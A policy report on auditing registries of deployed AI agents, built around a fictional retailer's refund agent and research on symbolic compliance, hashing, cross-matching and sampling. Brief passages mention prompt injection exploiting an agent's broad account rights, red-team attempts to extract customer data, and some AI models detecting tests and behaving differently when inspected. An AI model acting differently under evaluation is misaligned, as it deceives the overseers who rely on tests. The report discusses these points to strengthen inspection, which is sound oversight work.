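| Organisation and owner | Example Retail SA; Marta Silva, head of customer service; duty line open day and night | Person |
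| Purpose | Answers questions about orders; grants or refuses refunds for goods that arrived late or damaged | Person |
| People affected | Adult customers in France, Spain and Portugal; 1.2 million conversations a month; greatest risk to people who write the local language poorly | Both |
| Model, version and provider | Example Model 4.2, release of 2 November 2026, from Example AI Ltd; the retailer decides when to change it | Software |
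| Permissions | Reads the orders of the customer in the conversation; writes to that customer; refunds up to €200 per order to the original card; no daily limit | Software |
| Credentials and accounts | "refund-agent": reads all customers' orders, pays up to €200 per order; no other agent uses it | Software |
| Other agents | Calls courier agent 4471-0033 and reads its delivery notes | Software |
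| Human approval | None for refunds up to €200. Staff later review a random 5% of refusals; in the 90 days to 30 November 2026 they reversed 270 of 4,500 (6%), typically after two minutes | Software |
| Evaluation | 9 November 2026, by the retailer, with model version 4.2: 500 attempts in French and Spanish to obtain another customer's data, of which 3 succeeded | Both |
| Incidents | Past 12 months: one significant, on 14 March 2026, when the agent revealed 212 customers' addresses; no money lost; 31 lesser incidents | Both |
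| Logs | Refunds and other actions for 24 months, conversations for 6; the agent cannot edit them | Software |
| Stopping | Duty manager blocks the account; in a test on 20 October 2026, refunds stopped after 40 seconds and staff took over open conversations | Both |
| Dates | Started 3 February 2025; last changed 12 November 2026 (new model version); not retired | Software |
| *Signature* | *Marta Silva, 12 November 2026* | |

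Software supplies eight of the fourteen answers by itself and helps with four more. The retailer's staff write the other two, the owner and the purpose, entirely by hand.

An inspector could find several problems in this entry within minutes. The agent has no daily limit on refunds. Its account can read every customer's orders, although it needs only one customer's at a time. This broad access may help explain the leak in March. The retailer has not tested the agent's defences in Portuguese.

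The overrule rate can also be used to estimate how many wrong refusals the reviewers never saw. Staff reviewed 50 refusals a day, 5% of the total, so the agent refused about 1,000 refunds a day. If 6% of all refusals were wrong, as in the random sample, about 60 customers a day were wrongly refused a refund. The reviewers corrected three of these mistakes, and the other 57 customers had to complain or go without their money.

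## How can a complete entry hide the risk?

The retailer could rewrite two fields of its entry as follows, and software that looks only for blank fields would still accept it:

| Field | Original answer | Uninformative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads the orders of the customer in the conversation; writes to that customer; refunds up to €200 per order to the original card; no daily limit | Accesses order information and issues refunds as necessary to resolve customer requests, within limits set by company policy |
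| Human approval | None for refunds up to €200; staff later review a random 5% of refusals and reverse 6% of those | Trained staff review the agent's decisions through a documented quality process and can intervene at any time |

The new answers could all be true. Staff do review the agent's decisions, though they check only one in twenty refusals and none of the refunds it pays. But an inspector could no longer see that refunds have no daily limit, or work out that reviewers miss about 57 wrongly refused customers a day.

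A form that required a number would be harder to fill with empty phrases. But the retailer could still enter a real daily limit of €10 million, which would hardly ever stop a payment because its agent could pay out at most €8 million in a day.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Research on employment and privacy law suggests that organisations drift towards such paperwork when nobody checks what it achieves.

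### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, developed the best-known explanation by studying how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide how to prevent it. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. These structures are symbolic because they signal attention to the law. Some also help prevent discrimination, but others are merely symbolic, such as an office with no power to overrule a manager.

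Personnel managers and lawyers spread the structures among employers as good practice. Judges eventually began to accept them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates shape what counts as compliance.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of a structure that an employer had not discriminated. This was most likely when the employee had little power and the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as a manager's motive. An AI agent's safety is also hard to observe, and the people the agent harms often have little power.

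*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. In a 2000 case, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment to her supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court still counted the policy in the employer's favour, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

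Judges who looked more closely could reach the opposite result. In 1986 a Mississippi power company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against nepotism. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it.

The individual cases show that a court can know a safeguard is defective and still give the employer credit for it. The statistics don't prove that policies changed judges' minds, since a judge who already favoured the employer might cite its policies as justification.

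Officials could treat a complete registry entry in the same way. The AI AGENT Act would require some deference of this kind by presuming that certified providers comply. If certifiers checked only documents, a provider with good paperwork and a dangerous agent would benefit from that presumption.

### Audits of procedures

An outside audit may not solve the problem. Michael Power, an accounting professor at LSE, described what the university calls an explosion in the use of auditing to govern organisations. Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they check its internal controls instead. This gives the organisation a reason to produce controls that are easy to audit, such as signed forms and meeting minutes, whether or not they improve its work. Power's thesis describes a broad trend and does not measure how often audits fail. Power looked back on it self-critically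 in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022).

For example, in 2011 and 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Google and Facebook to have outside assessors examine their privacy programmes every two years. An FTC official said at the time that auditors would make sure the companies kept their promises.

Gray (2018) read the published assessments for *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* and found much less. Google's assessor confirmed seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme, employees who worked on it, and a process for assessing risks. Facebook's assessor had to explain why the company's controls suited its size and the sensitivity of its data, but mostly repeated the wording of the order.

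Both companies had chosen a type of audit that relies on management's statements, so the reasoning could be circular. Management stated that its programme was reasonable, and the assessor certified the programme on that basis. Gray points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually involve problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, which management's own statements will rarely reveal. The public versions are heavily redacted, so the assessors may have seen better evidence than those versions show.

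### Privacy work inside companies

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applies Edelman's theory to privacy law, using interviews with lawyers, engineers and privacy staff. The GDPR addresses risks to the people whose data an organisation holds, but a senior company lawyer told Waldman that many privacy programmes he had seen focused more on risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If the retailer's staff thought this way, they might describe their agent's defences against hackers in detail and forget the customer who writes poor Spanish.

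Checklists made matters worse at some companies. A former engineer remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Waldman told Solove, another privacy scholar, in an interview that technology companies could reduce GDPR duties such as record keeping and impact assessments to box-ticking. Waldman's later book draws on dozens more interviews and, according to a review in Jotwell, describes well-meaning privacy staff whose employers limit their influence and redirect their work towards collecting data.

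Interviews like these can't show how common the problem is, and Waldman accepts that many companies take privacy seriously. Concern about risks to the company can even help, because the threat of a large fine may persuade executives to listen to their privacy staff.

#### Evidence that it can work

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who had compared the two US departments' impact assessments, reached a more hopeful conclusion about companies. Their *Privacy in Europe* (2013) used interviews and questionnaires to study corporate privacy work in Germany, France and Spain, and compared it with their earlier findings from the United States.

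Before the GDPR, leading German and American companies had senior privacy officers with access to top management. They also had privacy specialists in their product design teams, who could object before the company settled on a design. Spanish companies mostly left privacy to central legal staff, and French companies varied widely. Companies in Spain and France concentrated on formal requirements, including registration with the authority. France relied heavily on registration at the time, while Germany had avoided a large registration system.

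German privacy officers were confident that they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had worked in all these countries explained that the Germans thought of compliance as a continuing process, while the others thought it meant meeting every formal requirement.

This is a warning for registry designers, because a long form can take up the time of the people who should be improving the agent. The evidence is limited, though, because both studies rely largely on privacy officers' accounts of how they worked and don't measure whether people's data was safer as a result. For the American study, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed officers whose peers considered them industry leaders, so ordinary companies may have done worse.

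#### What separates the two outcomes

The two bodies of research seem to disagree about vague laws. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's work, lists ambiguous law as one of three causes of symbolic compliance, along with a lack of clear measures of results and intermediaries such as lawyers. Bamberger and Mulligan think open-ended rules encouraged German and American companies to develop their own expertise.

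The difference probably depends on who can challenge a company's reading of the law. German companies had works councils, which represent employees, and data protection officers whose independence the law protected. American companies faced the FTC, campaign groups, the press and the risk of lawsuits. A vague rule is more likely to produce real work when groups like these can dispute what the company has done. When they can't, or when a court accepts any policy as sufficient, the company can settle for whatever is cheapest.

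Measurable goals also help. Krieger and colleagues cite research on employers that had agreed with the US government to hire or promote more women and minorities by set dates. The agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. A registry comes closer to such a goal if it records the share of refusals that staff reversed, rather than just the existence of a review procedure, provided that someone reads the figure and can act on it.

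### Patterns in registry entries

Agent registries are too new for anyone to know how deployers will fill them in. Some of the patterns below are familiar from older paperwork, and others are predictions based on how agents work and what deployers could gain.

| Pattern | Observed or predicted? |
|---|---|
| Filler answers | Observed in Irish processing records and the US inventory of government AI |
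| A purpose that covers anything | Observed in privacy policies |
| Risk rated just below a threshold | Partly observed: US agencies removed risk labels, but nobody has shown that they did so to avoid duties |
| One deployment split into several | Predicted |
| Several deployments merged into one | Partly observed: US agencies may report everyday uses of AI in bulk |
| Policy stricter than the credentials | Predicted |
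| A human reviewer who approves everything | Predicted, although US agencies have cited human checks when they classed a use as lower-risk |
| Evaluation of an older version | Observed in the FBI's assessment of face searches |
| Responsibility passed between provider and deployer | Predicted, although the US tax authority did not know that a contractor was using AI |
| References the reader cannot open | Observed in Irish processing records and Snap's impact assessment |

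#### Vague answers and closed documents

**Filler answers** often contain words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" or "robust". An inspector can spot them by asking whether any deployer would write the opposite. No company would report "insufficient monitoring", so a reader learns nothing from "sufficient monitoring". Software can also flag an answer that appears word for word in hundreds of other entries, or one that repeats the question, as Facebook's assessor repeated the FTC's order.

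**A broad purpose** does more damage, because the deployer may never have to update the entry. If the retailer wrote that its agent "supports customers throughout their shopping journey", it could later let the agent sell insurance or set individual prices without reporting a new purpose. Privacy policies use similar language. AdExchanger's *The FTC Probes Privacy Disclosure Efficacy* quotes, almost verbatim, a policy under which the company may pass visitors' data to other firms, some of which may use it for their own ends "as necessary". An inspector can recognize such language by the words "may" and "as necessary", and can also ask the deployer to name a task that would fall outside the stated purpose.

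**References to closed documents**, such as "See risk register, version 7", look precise and suggest that someone has done the work, but a reader outside the company can't tell whether version 7 has forty pages or one. If a document has to stay confidential, such as a list of prompts that trick the agent, the deployer can state its date and main findings in the entry. Someone without a company login should try every link to find the ones outsiders can't open.

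#### Scores and boundaries

**Scores just below a threshold** can hide risk when a deployer's own score decides its duties. In California's first report of high-risk systems, agencies put every system below the threshold. If stricter duties begin at 50, a single score of 49 may be accurate. But if 300 entries score 49 and only 40 score 50, some deployers have probably adjusted their answers. Dated drafts of the assessment are better evidence about a single agent, because the deployer would need to explain a score that fell while the agent stayed the same.

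**Splitting** a deployment into several can achieve the same result without a false answer. Suppose officials inspect every deployment that can pay out more than €100,000 a day. The retailer could divide its refund agent by product type into ten deployments, each with a daily limit of €50,000. None would reach the threshold, but together they could pay out €500,000 a day. US law forbids a similar practice, breaking up cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file above $10,000. Entries with the same owner, payment account and start date would expose the split.

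**Merging** agents into one entry hides a bad result in an average. Each day, the retailer's staff review 50 refusals and reverse three of them, or 6%. Suppose the retailer put the refund agent in the same entry as an agent that gives out opening hours, and staff reviewed 950 of the second agent's answers without finding a mistake. The combined rate would be only 0.3%. Separate figures for each kind of action would reveal the 6%. A merged entry also tends to list more permissions than any single task needs, such as both "answers general questions" and "pays refunds".

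Splitting and merging can also be innocent. The retailer may have ten product teams that built their agents separately, or one team that thinks of all customer service as a single system.

#### True answers to a different question

**A policy can be stricter than the credentials.** The retailer could truthfully write that its agent "may only view the current customer's orders", although the agent's account can open every order in the database. If a prompt injection succeeds, the agent can do anything its account allows, regardless of the policy. Phrases such as "may only", "is instructed to" and "is not permitted to" are therefore warning signs, while an inspector can test a claim that the agent "cannot" do something. A list of the account's rights, taken directly from the access system, would show where they exceed the policy.

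A security expert quoted by Gray draws the same distinction with passwords. An assessment checks whether a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a security auditor tries to set a weak one.

**Human review** can take place without changing any decisions. An employee at the benefits office could review every recommendation and approve them all. New York City's law on hiring software gives employers a reason to stress such reviews, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Even an overrule rate can mislead if it includes trivial corrections. If the employee fixed the greeting in 6% of letters but never changed a decision, the office could report that staff had corrected 6% of the agent's work. The number of cases in which the outcome changed, and the time spent on each, would show whether the review matters.

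**An old evaluation** can be accurate but mislead readers about the current agent. The retailer tested its agent with version 4.2 of the model in November 2026. If it moves to version 4.3 in January and the entry says only that the agent "passed security testing", readers will assume the result still applies. The new version might resist attacks better or worse, and nobody will know until someone tests it. The same problem can arise without a new model, for example when the retailer adds a tool that changes delivery addresses. Readers can spot the problem if the evaluation date is earlier than the date of the last change, or if the test result has no version number.

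#### Responsibility that nobody accepts

A provider and a deployer can each reasonably say that the other is responsible for testing. The retailer might write that the model's provider carries out safety testing. The provider might state in its documentation that customers are responsible for testing the model in their own setting. Both statements can be true even if nobody has tested the agent as a whole.

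A contract can make this gap look smaller than it is. One of the seven points in Google's assessment was that the company had contracts with third parties capable of protecting privacy. Such a contract may help decide who pays after an accident, but it doesn't show that either side did the work beforehand.

An inspector who compares the retailer's entry with the provider's documentation can see the contradiction within minutes and then ask both companies who tested this configuration and when. If neither can name a person and a date, the entry should be marked "not tested".

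## How can an entry be tested against the facts?

Some checks cost much more than comparing two documents, but they can find faults that cheaper ones miss. Suppose the retailer's entry had these five faults:

| Fault | Cheapest check likely to find it | Why cheaper checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner field contains "n/a" | Automated validation | No check is cheaper |
| In June, someone rewrote the March version | A signed entry | The new text is as well formed as the old |
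| The agent runs on model version 4.3, but the entry gives 4.2 | Cross-matching with the provider's records | Version 4.2 exists, and the retailer did sign the entry |
| A second agent pays refunds through the same account | An identifier on each action | The payment company's records show only the account |
| The search tool can open other customers' orders | Live inspection | Nobody outside the retailer has a record of this |

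### Automated validation

Software can check an entry as it arrives, at almost no cost. It can reject a blank field, a model version that the provider never released, or a daily refund limit lower than the limit for one refund. It can also check the arithmetic, such as whether 270 reversals in 4,500 reviews is 6%.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and send it to the authorities in a fixed format.

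In 2024 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) ran a voluntary trial with 1,039 firms. The ESAs applied 116 checks to nearly 1,000 registers, and only 6.5% passed them all. Half of the others failed fewer than five checks.

The pass rate is low partly because each firm must pass 116 checks. If mistakes were independent, a firm with a 97.7% chance of passing each check would pass them all only about 6.5% of the time. Authorities learn more from which checks a firm failed than from whether it passed them all, because a misspelt name matters less than a missing supplier.

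The first official filing, in 2025, had other problems. According to AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a paper by an association of financial firms, national authorities interpreted the same validation rules differently. Some rejected a file before reviewing all of it, so a firm could correct one error and then learn of another. Many common errors were trivial, such as a capital letter where the software expected a lowercase one. AFME's members want less paperwork, but the complaint seems fair because Ireland's central bank has since changed its portal to show several errors at once.

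A file can also pass every technical check and still contain nonsense. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives two examples of answers that new checks would catch: "not applicable" as a supplier's name, and "9999999DUMMY99999999" as the identification code of a supplier's parent company. The European Banking Authority, one of the ESAs, planned these checks for April 2026. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, warned firms in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026) that they might have to resubmit a register even if the regulator's portal had marked it "Accepted". An agent registry should use a more modest label, such as "format checked".

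The form may have led firms to enter dummy codes. AFME points out that DORA requires an official company identifier for each supplier, although suppliers have no general duty to obtain one. A firm whose supplier had no identifier might invent one to get its file accepted. This is another reason for a registry to accept "not known" as an answer.

*DORA Additional Data Quality Feedback* (2026), from the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen, lists 23 of the new checks and says that the previous collection had revealed several flaws. Twenty-one deal with names and identification codes. Another tests whether the country of a supplier's headquarters matches the supplier's identifier, and the last compares a firm's total assets with its other reports where possible. None of the 23 would reveal that a firm had left out a supplier.

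Imperfect registers can still be useful. The ESAs used data from them to identify nineteen suppliers as critical to the financial sector, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). A supplier that hundreds of firms depend on will probably stand out even if some of them misspell its name. But an official investigating one firm needs that firm's register to be accurate.

### Signed manifests

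A deployer can sign its entry, or the manifest behind it, so that nobody can secretly change it later. This relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a document:

1. The retailer's software runs the entry through a standard formula such as SHA-256. The result is always 64 characters long, however long the entry is.
2. The retailer signs the hash with a private key that only it holds.
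3. The registry stores the signed hash with the date.
4. Months later, an inspector runs the retailer's copy of the entry through the same formula and compares the two hashes.

Changing even one character, such as the 2 in "€200", makes the new hash look completely different. If the hashes match, the inspector can be confident that the entry is the one the retailer signed, because there is no publicly known practical way to make two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

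The retailer therefore could not pass off a June version of its entry as the March one, which it could do with a GDPR processing record.

However, the formula works equally well on a false entry. If the retailer writes "€200" when the real limit is €500, the hash will prove for years that the retailer wrote "€200". *The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026), a technical draft by a project that runs its own registry of agents, states that a match proves that the content has not changed, and that verifiers must not present it as proof that the content was true. The signature still helps somewhat against lies, because it makes it harder for the retailer to deny later that it made the claim.

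The draft also deals with a registry that rewrites its own history. Each new record contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain of hashes. Every five minutes the registry signs a summary of the whole log. Independent witnesses check that this summary continues the last one they saw, sign it themselves, and publish their signatures where the registry cannot alter them. If a deployer invented a year of careful testing, the dates would reveal it, because all the records would have entered the log after the tests supposedly took place.

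However, two reviewers of the project's own verification program each found a case in which it took the key for checking a signature from the file it was testing. A forger could have made up a history, signed it with a new key and included that key in the file. So an inspector should get the retailer's public key from somewhere else, such as the registry. The draft is one project's proposal, not an agreed standard, and nobody outside the project has yet built a verifier from it.

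A manifest is much more useful when it controls what the agent can do. *AgentHub* compares agent manifests to those of Android apps, which list the permissions an app needs. The operating system checks the list, so an app cannot use the camera unless its manifest includes that permission. If the retailer's payment system read the refund limit from the registry entry, the agent could not exceed that limit, and the retailer would have to update the entry to raise it.

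### Cross-matching

Cross-matching means comparing an entry with records that the registrant did not write. Several kinds of record could help to test the retailer's entry:

- **Identity systems** list the accounts that a company has given to software, and what each account may do. An account with no matching entry may belong to an unregistered agent. The company runs the system itself, so an official should prefer a direct export to a list that an employee has typed.
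- **Model providers' customer records** show which companies pay for a model, which version they use and how much. They don't show what each company uses it for.
- **Payment and platform logs** show what agents did. If the log contains a refund of €350, the €200 limit in the entry is wrong or does not work.
- **Incident reports** describe failures in more detail than any other record, but only after something has gone wrong.

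#### Derivatives reports

Europe's financial regulators already do this on a very large scale for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. EU rules generally require both sides of a contract to report it, so software can look for unpaired reports. In mid-2024, just after a major change to the reporting rules, about 30% of reports were unpaired. By the end of 2025 the share had fallen to 10–12%, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority.

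Following up with firms seems to have reduced misreporting. ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of them (65%). ESMA attributes most of the improvement to the authorities' work. But the firms were also getting used to a new reporting format, and ESMA does not compare them with firms that nobody contacted. Fines probably played a small part, since authorities across the EU imposed only €90,000 for this kind of reporting breach in 2024.

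A mismatch does not show who made the mistake. When two firms report different numbers of contracts with each other, ESMA cannot tell in advance which is wrong, and national authorities may have to question both. Some apparent errors also turned out to be false alarms. If a provider's records show version 4.3 and the retailer's entry shows 4.2, the retailer may have failed to update its entry, or the provider may have recorded a test as normal use. A registry should therefore ask about a mismatch before treating it as a breach.

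Two records can also agree because they have the same source. If the retailer left the agent out of the registry and told its payment company that the account belonged to a person, the two records would match. Logs of what the account did are better evidence here than descriptions of it. For example, an account that pays refunds seconds apart at four in the morning probably doesn't belong to a person.

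#### Incident reports

DORA requires financial firms to report both their suppliers and their major technology incidents, so authorities can compare the two records. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Outside suppliers caused nearly a third of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

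That makes roughly 1,100 opportunities to check whether a firm had listed the supplier that failed. An authority could do the same with agents by looking up the agent behind each incident and checking whether its entry listed the permissions it used. But an authority can check only a small part of a register this way. With an average of 0.18 major incidents per firm, at least 82% of firms reported none, and their registers could have contained many mistakes. Pillsbury also notes that reporting practices differ across the EU, so a firm that reported no incidents may just be less willing to report them.

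### Identifiers on each action

Logs are easier to match with the registry if every action carries the deployment's number. India has applied this idea to algorithmic trading, in which software places stock exchange orders by following programmed rules. Indian exchanges already required identifiers on these orders when the country's securities regulator, SEBI, extended the system in February 2025 to small investors who trade through brokers' software connections (*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, 2025).

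Under these rules, a broker needs the exchange's approval for each algorithm and for any change to it. The exchange issues an identifier, which every order from that algorithm must carry. The exchange also tests algorithms in simulation and monitors how they behave. It can block all orders with a particular identifier, so it can stop a faulty algorithm without waiting for the broker or the developer.

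An exchange can enforce part of this automatically. Each order contains a code for whether software placed it and a field for the algorithm's identifier. Since August 2025, the National Stock Exchange of India has rejected currency derivatives orders in which the two disagree, according to its *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025). For example, it rejects an order marked as algorithmic that has no identifier.

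This check can't catch a broker that marks an algorithm's order as manual and leaves out the identifier, because the two fields then agree. SEBI therefore requires brokers to have systems that detect orders arriving faster than a set number per second. Investors who write their own software don't have to register it unless its orders exceed that speed.

The rules were also slow to take effect. SEBI moved the start date from 1 August 2025 to 1 October. Most brokers were still not ready, and SEBI (2025) gave them a series of intermediate deadlines, including a practice trading session by 3 January 2026. Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new small investors for this kind of trading. The system became binding on all brokers only on 1 April 2026. The delay suggests that changing the systems of everyone who handles identifiers takes more work than issuing the identifiers.

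Identifiers would be harder to apply to agents generally. All orders on an exchange pass through a single system that can reject them, but the retailer's agent deals with couriers, customers and a payment company, and none of them sees everything it does. Payments are a sensible place to start, because a payment company can refuse any transaction that lacks a valid identifier and already keeps detailed logs.

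People who deal with agents could also have their own reasons to insist on identification. In the scheme of Arbel and colleagues, an action taken for an A-corp without its digital certificate would not legally count as the company's act. A courier that accepted an unsigned order might then be unable to make the A-corp pay, so it would probably check the certificate even if no inspector required it.

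An identifier links an action to an entry but does not show that the entry is accurate. The retailer could also run an unregistered agent under the refund agent's number. Unusual activity, such as sudden orders for stock under that number, might reveal this.

### Live inspection

Inspectors can examine the running agent itself. This takes skilled people and the deployer's cooperation, but it is the only method that can show what the agent does in situations that no log has yet recorded.

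The inspectors first watch an employee export the rights of the account named in the entry directly from the access system, then compare them with the registered permissions. They should also ask for every other account that can pay refunds, because the entry could be right about one account and omit another. They then test the limits. Using a test customer and order, they can ask the agent for a refund of €201 or ask about another customer's parcel. If the payment system blocks the €201 refund, the limit works, but if only the agent refuses, a cleverer request might succeed.

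**Running test cases.** The retailer's entry reports that 3 of 500 attempts to obtain another customer's data succeeded, or 0.6%. If that rate is right, inspectors who make 100 similar attempts have only about a 45% chance of seeing even one success, so finding none would be weak evidence for the reported rate. Five successes would be strong evidence against it, because that would happen less than once in a thousand such tests if the true rate were 0.6%. A small test can therefore show that a reported rate is far too low, but it can't confirm that the rate is accurate. Inspectors should also repeat each case, since an agent may respond differently to the same message.

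Announced tests can produce misleading results. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and researchers found much higher emissions when they measured cars on the road. A deployer could similarly prepare a more careful configuration for inspectors. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Inspectors can reduce both problems by posing as ordinary customers and by checking in the logs that their conversations went to the same configuration as everyone else's.

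**Testing the stop procedure.** According to the entry, refunds stopped after 40 seconds in the retailer's own test. Inspectors can ask the duty manager to repeat the test at a time they choose, perhaps in one country during a quiet hour. They should time it from the request to the last refund, then check for anything still running. The courier agent, for example, may be working on tasks it has already received. A payment company that can block the account from outside, as Indian exchanges can block an algorithm, is a useful backup if the manager doesn't answer the phone.

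The inspectors should record the model version, the permissions and the hash of the entry, because their results, like those of the deployer's own tests, apply only to the agent as it was when tested.

### How many entries to inspect

An authority can't inspect every deployment, but a random sample can show whether false entries are common. Suppose a share *p* of all entries is materially false, meaning that the true answer would have changed an official's decision. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* entries in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

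1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of entries are false and the authority inspects 59, this gives 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of entries that are false | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The size of the register hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so inspecting 59 entries is about as informative for a register of 10,000 as for one of a million. If all 59 are accurate, the authority can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all entries are false, but it can't conclude that none are.

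The formula assumes that an inspection always exposes a false entry. If inspectors would notice only half of the false entries, the share they can detect falls from 5% to 2.5%, and 59 inspections have about a 78% chance of finding one. The authority would then need 119 inspections. If each inspection took two people three days, the work would rise from 354 to 714 working days.

The sample must also be random. Inspectors will usually find more faults by checking suspicious entries, such as those that failed cross-matching, but the share of faults among those entries is a poor guide to the share among the rest. An authority could inspect 59 random entries a year to measure how reliable the register is, and use its remaining time to inspect suspicious ones. If 3 of the 59 are false, the best estimate for the whole register is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

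### How many agents are missing

An authority cannot find unregistered agents by sampling the register's entries. It can estimate how many are missing by comparing the register with a second, independent list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a register contains 800 agents. A payment company's logs reveal 200 agents that should be on it, and 120 of those are. The register therefore covers 120 of 200, or 60%, of the agents on the second list. If it covers the same share of all agents, the total is:

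800 × 200 / 120 ≈ 1,333

About 533 agents would then be missing from the register. The authority knows about 80 of them from the payment logs and can contact their deployers. The other 453 or so are on neither list. Chance alone makes the total number of agents uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 1,200 to 1,500.

The more serious uncertainty comes from assuming that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an agent no more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption is often false. Large companies are more likely to register their agents, and their agents are also more likely to appear in a payment company's logs. The lists then overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimate of the total too low.

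The following invented figures produce the same 800, 200 and 120, but the true total is 2,000:

| | Agents that exist | On the register | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 800 | 640 | 140 | 112 |
| Small companies | 1,200 | 160 | 60 | 8 |
| All companies | 2,000 | 800 | 200 | 120 |

The register covers 40% of agents, not 60%. The authority can correct the error by calculating separately for large and small companies, which gives 640 × 140 / 112 = 800 agents for large companies and 160 × 60 / 8 = 1,200 for small ones. This works only if the authority knows which differences matter, and an overlap of eight agents is too small for a precise result. The estimate would still leave out agents that their owners deliberately hide from both lists.

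The estimate will instead be too high if agents on one list are less likely to be on the other. A journalist who looks specifically for unregistered agents will compile a list with little overlap, which makes the register look less complete than it is. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If the register has "Example Retail SA" and the payment company has "ER Online", software may count one agent as two. If this happened to 20 of the 120 shared agents, the estimate would rise from 1,333 to 1,600.

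The second list should also contain only agents that the law requires deployers to register. The Dutch auditors' list of government AI systems included many experiments and low-risk systems, so the national register could have covered much more than 5% of the systems that mattered most, or no more than 5% of them.

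## Who should do the checking, and who should see the registry?

Whoever checks an entry needs access to the evidence, the skill to understand it, and the power to make the deployer fix a fault. Cost and independence matter too. No candidate does well on all five, as this rough comparison shows:

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own audit staff | Full, every day | Know the company's systems | Weak | Deployer pays | Can only warn managers |
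| Paid certifier | Whatever the client allows | Can be high | Weak if the client chooses it | Deployer pays | Can refuse a certificate |
| Registry office | Entries, and any records the law lets it demand | Good with data, must hire AI experts | Strong if politicians leave it alone | New public staff | Can reject or mark entries, perhaps fine |
| Sector regulator | Legal right to inspect its own sector | Knows the business, varies on AI | Usually strong | Extra public staff | Can often fine or stop a company |
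| Platform or payment company | What the agent does on its service | High | Mixed, may run a rival agent | Low | Can refuse an agent at once |
| Auditor general | Government records | High in auditing | Strong | Low, as it does few audits | Can only recommend |
| The public | Published fields and personal experience | Varies | Strong | Unpaid time | Complaints, publicity, some lawsuits |

The deployer's own staff should do most of the routine checking because they can look at the agent at any time. But they work for the managers who would have to pay for a fix, so someone else has to check their results.

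### New York City's hiring law

New York City combined paid auditors, public scrutiny and a regulator that mostly waited for complaints. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software each year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants about the software.

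The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test, so two employers could use the same software and only the one that admitted to relying on it would need an audit.

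For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have put the report where nobody would find it. The paper calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

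Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The software may have been fair, or bad results may have gone unpublished. In related interviews, auditors said that many of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Those clients had a financial reason to withhold it, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published bad result could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

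#### What the regulator missed

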